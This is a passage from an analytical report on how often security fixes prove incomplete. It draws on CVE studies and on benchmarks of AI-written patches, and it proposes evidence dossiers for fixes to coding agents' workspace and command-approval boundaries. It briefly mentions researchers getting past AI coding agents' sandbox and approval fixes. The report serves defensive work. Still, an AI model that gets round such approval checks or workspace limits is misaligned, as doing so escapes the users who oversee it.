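The most likely reason is that Qi and colleagues looked only at patches listed in the NVD. Li and Paxson point out that NVD staff are unlikely to keep following a CVE after publishing its entry. In their data, the NVD listed several changes for only 11.5% of CVEs, about half the share they found when they also searched the projects' histories. Qi and colleagues would also miss a leftover flaw that received its own CVE, as PraisonAI's did, because it would look like a separate vulnerability. Their 2.6% is therefore best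 read as a minimum for this kind of software.

Qi and colleagues' definition of "incomplete" also leaves out many sibling paths. If developers repaired one place and later found the same flaw elsewhere in the same version, the case went into a separate category, which has 30 entries. A further 830 CVEs needed separate patches for different versions or projects. A typical case that they do count as incomplete comes from XFS, a Linux file system. The developers set a maximum for a number that XFS reads from disk, but XFS stored the number in a form that allows negative values, so it could misread a very large number as a negative one and let it pass the check. This was an input variant, and the developers took 18 days to fix it.

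### Leftovers in the Linux kernel

Liu and colleagues found their 26 cases by searching 17 databases and mailing lists for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect". They didn't collect successful fixes, so the cases can't show how often fixes fail. Their paper says that 12% of security fixes are incomplete, but it cites Li and Paxson for this, so the figure isn't an independent estimate. It appears to be the sum of Li and Paxson's 7% and 5%, which includes fixes that only introduced a new error and counts fixes with both problems twice.

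The cases are more useful for showing how fixes leave flaws behind. In some, developers fixed the visible crash without finding its cause. In others, they understood the cause but overlooked similar code. One such fix corrected several file systems but missed another, tmpfs. In a third group, the fix contained a mistake. Most of the remaining flaws took between 50 and 200 days to find, but one, caused by a misspelled variable name, took 1,564.

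Liu and colleagues report that incomplete fixes have become rarer since about 2010 and that people now find them sooner. Both trends could appear even if nothing had improved, because the researchers finished their work in August 2022 and could not count flaws found later. If a 2021 fix left a flaw that took four years to find, their data would not include it.

They also searched for similar code that developers had missed when fixing 1,615 kernel CVEs, and found two more cases. In one, the maintainers had already repaired the missed code without requesting a CVE, so only someone who read the code history would know. In the other, developers added support for a new type of processor in 2018 by reusing older code that lacked a fix from 2017. The original fix had covered every processor type that existed when it was written, so a retest in 2017 could not have found the flaw.

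### Why attackers' favourites give a different figure

In June 2022, Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, reviewed the 18 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited so far that year before a fix was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

Stone counted only exploited flaws, so her figure doesn't mean that half of all patches fail. Vendors issue thousands of fixes a year that never lead to an exploited variant. Her count does show that attackers gain a lot from the failures. Even if nearly all of a vendor's fixes are complete, most attacks on its users could still exploit the few that aren't.

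### Patches graded against tests their authors could not see

Researchers can test patches experimentally instead of waiting for someone to find a remaining flaw by chance, which is slow and unreliable. They choose flaws they already understand, ask for a patch, and run tests that the patch's author hasn't seen. Every patch then gets the same scrutiny. The recent experiments of this kind use patches written by AI agents, mostly for software other than coding agents, so they don't measure how well Anthropic or Cursor fixes its own product.

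Researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects to fix, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports. They checked whether the input that had crashed each program still did so, then ran the tests that the project's maintainers had added with the real fix. The newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. A third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

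A patch can fail a test even if it fixed the vulnerability. In one example, from the programming language PHP, a patch stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including calls that PHP is supposed to handle. That patch is bad for users, but it may have fixed the vulnerability.

A correct patch can also fail because of the test. In one case, the agent's fix was correct, but the benchmark recorded a failure because a test the agent had written clashed with the maintainers' test file. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' tests often reflect where they located the cause and how they chose to fix it, so a sound patch that takes another approach may fail. The one-third figure is therefore an upper limit on the remaining flaws that these tests detected, but the patches may have others that the tests didn't cover.

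*PatchBench* comes closer to isolating the flaws that remain. The researchers built 213 tasks from 32 projects and tested 11 agents in stages.

| Test | Share of tasks passed by the three best agents |
|---|---|
| The original crashing input no longer works | Over 97% |
| Related crashing inputs no longer work either | 75–82% |
| The program also still behaves as intended | 57–59% |

Only the drop between the first two rows concerns completeness. Of the patches that would have passed a replay test, roughly 16% to 23% failed when the researchers tried related inputs. The further drop to 57–59%, which *PatchBench* attributes to the behaviour checks, comes from patches that broke something else.

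The related inputs came from a fuzzer, so they are mostly variants of the original crashing input and may not reach other code paths with the same flaw. A bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows what they can miss. The fault was in the part of mruby that prepares a program to run, but the crash happened later, in the part that runs it. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. The reported input no longer caused the crash, but a similar operation on a different kind of data still triggered the same error because it went through a routine the agent hadn't changed.

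The researchers deliberately chose harder-than-average tasks. The proper fix for each flaw lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent couldn't succeed just by patching the place where the program crashed. The researchers also audited the human developers' fixes they planned to use as answers, and discarded some tasks because the official fix hadn't removed the cause of the flaw. This shows that a maintainer's patch is not always a reliable standard for judging other patches.

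### 1Password's 6,080 patches

The worst figures come from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) by 1Password, a password manager company. 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recent flaws. It excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080. Of these, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour in some other way. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. According to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the original flaw.

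Even the successful patches were often fragile. More than a third blocked the way to a dangerous operation without removing it. For a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, both models often neutralised particular characters in the user's text before passing it to an unsafe evaluator, which is like adding a forbidden case. The proper, structural fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

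Keith Hoodlet, a co-author of the study, told eSecurityPlanet that only about 17% of the clean patches addressed the root cause. That seems to conflict with 1Password's own statement about fragile patches. He probably meant 17% of all the patches, which is about how many would be clean and not fragile if a third of the clean patches were fragile.

The study has several limitations. It covered thousands of patches but only six flaws, each of which needed changes in several places for a complete fix. 1Password chose recent flaws because the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. Success varied considerably between flaws, so a different six could have given a very different average. The company also deliberately gave the models wrong information in some runs. The share of clean fixes was 31% when all the guidance was correct and 15% when the guidance about the cause or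 the repair was wrong. 1Password later acknowledged criticism that its restrictions on the models may have held them back.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, makes a more serious objection. It claims that the full paper admits the grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If that is right, the percentages are unreliable and probably flatter the models, since a grader that misses defects passes too many patches.

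Results on other benchmarks vary too widely for any single success rate to represent AI-written patches. In *CWE-bench* (2026), the leading agents repaired 79% of the flaws when allowed four attempts at each. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a best result of 28.33% in *SecProbe*, on tasks they generated themselves. In both benchmarks the agents also had to find each flaw themselves, so many of the failures may have come from not finding the flaw rather than from fixing it badly.

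### Why there is no rate for coding agents

Outsiders can't calculate what share of coding agent security fixes prove incomplete because they don't know how many fixes the vendors have made. Vendors also differ in what they announce, so one that publishes an advisory for every follow-up fix will seem to have more incomplete fixes than one that releases follow-up fixes silently.

The published cases are also a biased sample. A researcher who gets round a fix has something to write about, whereas one who tries and fails usually doesn't. Suppose that 7% of a vendor's fixes are incomplete, and that an incomplete fix is 20 times as likely as a complete one to appear in an article. Incomplete fixes would then make up

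(0.07 × 20) / (0.07 × 20 + 0.93) ≈ 60%

of the fixes that readers hear about. The factor of 20 is invented, but even a much smaller one would make it unsafe to infer a failure rate from the articles about Claude Code or Cursor.

The measured rate can also be too low, because some leftover flaws have not been found. If researchers eventually discover half of all incomplete fixes, a measured rate of 7% means a true rate of 14%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but Qi and colleagues' tests of automated tools suggest that leftover flaws are easy to miss. They tested seven models trained to recognise vulnerable code, and none reached 50% accuracy at telling partly fixed code from fully fixed code. FIRE, a program that searches for copies of a known flaw, found 52% of the other places that later needed their own patch, compared with 90% in its developers' evaluation. Newer tools could do better,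 since the tests excluded large language models, which may have seen the answers in training.

### Which figures carry over

Li and Paxson's 7% is the best general figure for fixes that a vendor's engineers write, but it is probably too low for fixes to a coding agent's security boundaries. Li and Paxson say their method underestimates the problem, because they could find a follow-up fix only if its description mentioned the earlier fix or the CVE. The median security fix in their data changed only seven lines of code. Many such fixes add a missing check in one place, whereas command approval has to predict what a shell will do with any text a model might write. Their figure also covers only the flaw as reported, so the share of fixes that fail to close a whole vulnerability class must be at least as high.

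The 7% figure could be too high because the data is ten years old and some of the projects may have had far fewer people and tools than OpenAI or Google has today. These reasons seem weaker given how often RyotaK and Meged got past Anthropic's fixes, although their cases are part of the biased sample. Anyone who uses 7% as a starting probability should allow for a true value several times higher.

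The figures for AI-written patches probably overstate how often vendors' fixes fail. The experiments graded whatever the agent produced, while a vendor can have engineers review a patch and send it back. PatchBench and 1Password also used difficult flaws, although one of 1Password's six was in a coding agent, the Gemini CLI vulnerability that Google rated 10.0. If a vendor released AI-written patches after checking only that the reported trigger no longer worked, PatchBench's 16% to 23% would be a more relevant starting point than Li and Paxson's 7%.

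## What evidence would support a claim that a fix is complete

Whatever probability an outsider first assigns to a fix being incomplete, the vendor can lower it by publishing evidence about the fix. Even a lot of evidence won't lower it much if it all concerns the reported trigger.

### Ten kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Scope it bears on | What it rules out | How it can mislead |
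|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's statement | Usually the trigger | That the vendor ignored the report | "Fixed" can mean any of the three scopes, and the version may be wrong |
| Replay test with a control | The trigger | A patch that does nothing or is missing from the release | Any patch that blocks this one input passes |
| Input variants | Part of the boundary | A patch that recognises only the reported input | A hundred respellings may all test one rule |
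| The code change | The boundary, where the change applies | Doubt about how the changed code decides | It omits code that the developers left alone |
| Stated root cause and invariant | Whichever scope the vendor names | Later disagreement about what the vendor promised | The vendor can word the cause so narrowly that the claim is trivial |
| List of sibling paths examined | The boundary, or all boundaries if the list goes that far | A flaw on any listed path, if the findings are right | The dangerous path may be one that is not on the list |
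| Published regression tests | The paths that the tests cover | The same flaw coming back unnoticed in a later release | Developers can write a patch to fit the tests |
| Structural fix | The boundary, on every route through the new check | Unforeseen inputs on those routes | Other code may bypass the check or ignore its answer |
| Independent review with source access | The boundary or all boundaries, as agreed | Many mistakes that the vendor's engineers overlook in their own work | The vendor chooses the reviewer, the question and the hours |
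| Rewarded outside attack on the whole class | All boundaries in the announced class | Flaws that the participants could readily find in the time | Few people may have tried |

This order is rough, and a careful test of variants can be worth more than a hurried review. A vendor can write down a root cause and invariant without fixing anything, but they rank this high because outsiders need them to judge all the stronger evidence. They also make the claim refutable. For example, a single file written outside the workspace would refute "no request writes outside the workspace", while it is hard to say what would refute "we have addressed the issue".

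Reading the code change helps distinguish a structural fix from one that only blocks one more case, but it is a poor way to find remaining vulnerable code because it shows only the lines the developers touched. PraisonAI's fix, for example, did not touch its vulnerable template loader. Reviewers also need to know that the program users run was built from the published source. Reproducible builds let anyone confirm this, and in September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate added a control on them to its *Guidelines for software development* (2026). A vendor with a closed-source product could let a reviewer make the same check.

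To list the sibling paths, engineers should start from the effect they want to prevent rather than the report. For the workspace boundary, that means finding every place where the harness, or a program it starts, can write to the disk. SAFECode, an industry group for software security, concedes that it is hard to find all the places where some kinds of vulnerability might occur. Li had the same difficulty with a research prototype, and kept finding new faults in later reviews. If an outsider later finds a path that the vendor didn't list, the whole list becomes less credible, because the method that produced it may have missed other paths.

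Developers rerun regression tests on every release to catch old faults that return. Most of the other evidence describes one version, so these tests are especially useful for an agent that changes several times a week. They should cover permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, and the Australian Signals Directorate likewise asks developers to test positive and negative cases. To discourage its engineers from fitting the patch to these tests, a vendor could have someone else write a second set that the engineers can't see.

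A structural fix ranks higher because it covers inputs that nobody has thought of. SAFECode argues that secure development measures can make a whole class of vulnerability "extinct" if they are effective and developers can apply them wherever needed. Continue's command check fell short on the second condition. It analysed commands well, but the agent's automatic mode ignored the check whenever it required the user's approval.

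An independent reviewer with the source code can look for this sort of disconnection. To make the review useful to outsiders, the vendor should publish who did it, which version they read, how long they spent, what they left out and what they found. A review that found flaws, which the vendor then fixed, is often more convincing than one that found none, because it shows that the reviewers could find them. Reviewers who found none could show the same ability by finding the known flaws in an older version.

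In a rewarded attack, the vendor invites outsiders to break the invariant by any route and pays those who succeed. The participants may try routes that neither the vendor nor the reviewer considered. But if nobody succeeds, that is only good evidence if the vendor publishes how many people took part, roughly how long they worked, what it offered them and whether they had the source code. It should also publish valid reports that it closed as duplicates, because a route that still works shows the fix is incomplete even if the vendor already knew about it.

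### A dossier for a workspace fix

Suppose the vendor in the invented workspace example replaces its first patch with a better one and publishes its evidence. The vendor would begin with a precise claim: in version 5.0 on macOS and Linux, with the sandbox on, no request the model makes through the agent's built-in tools can create, change or delete a file outside the workspace.

It would then give the root cause, which is that the harness checked only the text of a destination's path. In version 5.0, all the file tools use one shared function. The function opens the destination folder, checks where that folder really is and writes through that open folder, so another program can't redirect the write by swapping in a link afterwards. For shell commands, the operating system blocks any write outside the workspace, including writes by programs the command starts.

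The central part is the list of routes. Everything in it is invented.

| Route to the disk | What the vendor found | What the vendor did | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool, reported notation | The reported flaw | Moved the tool to the shared function | Replay test |
| File tool, linked folder | The same faulty check | Same change | Published test |
| File tool, link swapped before the write | A gap between check and write | Same change | Published timing test and the reviewer's reasoning |
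| Approved shell command | Could write wherever the user could | Put it inside the sandbox | Published test |
| Undo feature | Restored old files with no check | Moved it to the shared function | Published test |
| The agent's own logs | Lie outside the workspace by design | Named them as an exception | Test that the model cannot choose their location |
| External tool servers | Run with the user's full rights | Left them out of the claim | The documentation |
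| Windows version | Not examined | Left it out of the claim | Nothing yet |

The undo feature is the most persuasive entry in the list because nobody outside had reported it, so the vendor must have looked beyond the report to find it. A list that showed every unreported route as already safe might have been accurate, but a hurried search would have produced the same list.

The rows that list exclusions are also useful, because without them some developers might assume that the fix covers them. A developer on Windows learns that the claim doesn't apply to them, and one who relies on an external tool server learns that the server needs its own protection.

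The remaining pages would report the tests, the review and the challenge. In this example, two reviewers spend three weeks examining the source code. They confirm that it produces the program users download, and they find a second way into the undo feature, which the vendor closes before release. The vendor then runs a 60-day challenge with 40 participants. None reports a write that breaks the claim, though one shows that an external tool server can change files anywhere, a risk already stated in the dossier.

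Besides rerunning the published tests, an outsider could have the operating system record every file that the agent and its child programs change, whichever part of the harness made the request. A few weeks of such records from ordinary work might reveal a way of changing files that the vendor forgot to list. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since ordinary work doesn't include attacks.

The dossier supports a claim that the fix is complete at the second scope, the workspace boundary, for the named settings. To claim completeness at the third scope, the vendor would have to look for the same mistaken trust in spelling elsewhere, starting with the network filter. The vendor could say in the dossier that it has not finished examining this filter without weakening the workspace claim.

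The vendor would also have to keep the dossier up to date. If version 5.1 added a tool for exporting reports, for example, the vendor would need to add a row to the list.

### What several clean checks add up to

An outsider who has several clean results can combine them, although the figures in this calculation are illustrations and not measurements. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a fix is incomplete, and that a review catches 60% of leftovers. If the review finds nothing, the chance falls to

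(0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 11.8%.

Among 1,000 fixes, for example, 250 would be incomplete, and the review would catch 150 of them. If it raised no false alarms about the 750 complete fixes, 850 fixes would pass, and 100 of those would be incomplete.

Now suppose that all 850 go through a second check, which catches 80% of leftovers. It finds 80 of the remaining 100, so 20 of the 770 fixes that pass both checks are incomplete:

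(0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.75) ≈ 2.6%.

The 2.6% figure holds only if the second check is as good at finding leftovers the review missed as it is at finding leftovers in general, and it is often worse. Two reviewers who start from the same list of routes will both miss a route that isn't on it, and two AI reviewers built on the same model may misread the same code. On its own, the second check would miss 50 of the 250 incomplete fixes, so the result depends on how many of those 50 the review also missed.

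| How the missed leftovers overlap | Incomplete fixes that pass both checks | Share of all fixes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0% |
| As if the checks were independent | 20 | 2.6% |
| As much as possible | 50 | 6.3% |

More checks don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a tenth of the leftovers, 25 of the 250, are on a route that none of the checks can reach. Even if the checks catch everything else, 25 of the 775 fixes that pass will still be incomplete (3.2%). That is a higher rate than the simple calculation gave for two checks. A different kind of check, such as the operating system's record of file changes, may therefore help more than a third review of the same list.

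Catch rates are also hard to know. FIRE's catch rate was 90% in its developers' tests but 52% in tests by Qi and colleagues. If a fix had a 25% chance of being incomplete before the check, a clean result would lower that chance to 3% at the higher catch rate and about 14% at the lower one. Vendors could estimate their own reviewers' catch rate by giving them old versions with known leftovers and measuring the share they find.

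The result also depends on the starting chance. The same two independent checks would lower a starting chance of 7% to 0.6%, and one of 50% to 7.4%. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of it came from the evidence and how much from the starting assumption.

### What standards and law require

Two international standards cover how vendors handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and telling users about a remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, and its current edition (ISO, 2019) includes finding the root cause as one step. Ruiz's *ISO/IEC 30111*, a security company's summary of the standard, adds that vendors should test their repairs, use what they learned to avoid similar flaws, and monitor whether each repair is complete.

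A vendor that followed this advice would do much of the work the dossier requires. But ISO standards are voluntary, and ISO asks vendors to document their procedures for handling vulnerabilities, which does not show the public what a particular search found.

The Australian guidelines come closer to demanding a complete fix. They call for root cause analysis and, "to the greatest extent possible", the repair of entire vulnerability classes. They also call for timely public disclosure of flaws, whether the developer or an outside researcher found them, which would rule out most silent fixes. However, the Australian Signals Directorate doesn't specify how broadly to define a class, and the control doesn't require developers to publish proof that they repaired one. The guidelines are part of Australia's Information Security Manual, so they don't automatically bind a vendor in California.

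The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* cover how approved organisations, called CNAs, identify vulnerabilities, assign numbers and publish records. A CVE record can therefore confirm that a flaw exists, but it is not evidence that the vendor fixed it well. When part of a flaw remains after a fix and gets its own CVE number, as happened with PraisonAI, the new record helps outsiders see that the fix was incomplete.

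AI laboratories now have a larger role in assigning CVE numbers. Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Anthropic can now number flaws in its own products, including Claude Code, without relying on another organisation, but it also has more say over which flaws get numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a separate role for AI companies whose systems discover large numbers of vulnerabilities. The pilot aims to keep the resulting records accurate and manageable, and participants must still follow the ordinary rules.

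The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed legal reporting duties since 11 September 2026 on manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software sold in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a remedy becomes available, or within a month for a severe security incident.

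The reports go to a national incident-response team and usually to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations that look after open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they are involved in development. The duties also cover products that were on sale before the rest of the Act applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation. A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated, like those Meged reported to Anthropic, would not by itself have to be reported.

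From 11 December 2027, the Act's general application date (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*), Annex I will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, including a description, the affected product and the severity. In justified cases, they can wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This should make silent fixes much rarer in products sold in the EU, but a vendor could comply by describing only the reported flaw.

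None of these rules requires a vendor to prove to outsiders that it looked for variants. The Australian control and the ISO standard encourage vendors to look for them, while the EU's new duties mainly concern telling people about the flaw.

### What coding agent vendors already publish

Among the coding agent fixes described so far, Google's fix for Gemini CLI comes closest to having enough public evidence to show that it is complete. Google's advisory indicated what kind of decision had failed, and the code is public. Outsiders would still need a list of the other places where Gemini CLI makes a similar decision, with the result of checking each one.

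Cursor's eventual statement about how its editor finds Git was also specific enough for outsiders to recognise a structural fix, though it covered nothing else.

Anthropic publishes more about flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that by 2 November it had sent 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629. *About this dashboard* defines "patched upstream" to mean only that a patch has landed since the report, so the 629 may include incomplete fixes.

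These findings could help show how often fixes fail. Anthropic could take a random sample of the 629 patches, look for another way around each one and publish the results. Unlike a collection of news reports, the sample would include fixes that worked. It wouldn't measure Anthropic's own fixes, but it would show how well this kind of check works on a large scale.

### Objections to publishing more

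Vendors can reasonably object that publishing details helps attackers. The Software Engineering Institute's guide to coordinated disclosure (2017) has a section titled "Releasing Partial Information Can Help Adversaries". A list of sibling paths could help an attacker more than an ordinary advisory because it describes several flaws at once, and it could also point to the same weaknesses in competing products.

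Vendors can reduce this risk by publishing in stages. Users need to know immediately which version is safe, which settings were affected and which invariant the fix restores. An invariant such as "the agent should not write outside the workspace" tells an attacker little. Vendors can publish the list of routes and the tests once most users have updated.

A vendor could also prove later that it had done the work on time. Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of hash commitments, which are short fingerprints of documents the company has not yet published. When the company releases a document, anyone can recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the ledger. If a vendor did this with its list of sibling paths, outsiders could tell if it had later added a path that a researcher found.

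A fingerprint shows that the document existed, but not that its contents are true. A vendor could also commit to several versions and reveal only the most flattering one. To prevent that, the vendor should label each ledger entry with its fix and promise a publication date for each document.

Some details may have to stay private for longer because the vendor hasn't yet fixed all the remaining flaws. An independent reviewer could then read the full list in confidence and publish a short conclusion with the scope, the hours spent and the number of open problems. This is weaker evidence than a list outsiders can check, because they would have to trust the reviewer. Collecting unfixed flaws in one place is also dangerous, so a vendor should give the list to as few people as the review needs. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*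 calls the EU's store of reports "an extraordinary target" if it falls into the wrong hands.

A stronger objection is that searching for related vulnerabilities takes time, and users may be exposed while engineers do it. The vendor can address this by releasing a narrow patch quickly and describing it as partial. Ruiz notes that temporary remedies are usual when the risk is high or critical. The vendor can claim that the fix is complete weeks later, or not at all if engineers find that the security boundary needs a redesign.

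Even then, no company could prepare a dossier for every bug. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs this year across all software, up from 48,171 in 2025. It makes more sense to write one dossier for each important boundary and update it when a new report arrives. Command-approval bypasses would be a good place to start, because Anthropic has already decided to repair them together.

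Vendors may also worry about being held to a claim that later proves wrong. Naming the invariant, version, platform and settings limits this risk, and so does careful wording. Garware deliberately avoids "complete fix," "certifies" and "secure" when describing clean results. A vendor could state that its engineers and reviewers found no remaining route within the named limits, and say what they examined. If someone later finds one, the vendor will have been wrong about the code without misleading anyone about the work it did.

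A claim that covers only one notation in one tool is easy to defend but almost useless, and the vendor may hope that readers remember only the word "fixed". Publishing the exclusions beside the claim makes it harder to mislead readers this way.

A candid vendor may look worse than a silent one, since its dossier would list flaws that competitors could also have. Large customers are in the best position to change this. ISO expects users to draw on ISO/IEC 30111 when they set purchasing requirements, and a company choosing a coding agent could ask every bidder for the same list of routes and exclusions, so that any vendor that declined would have to explain why.
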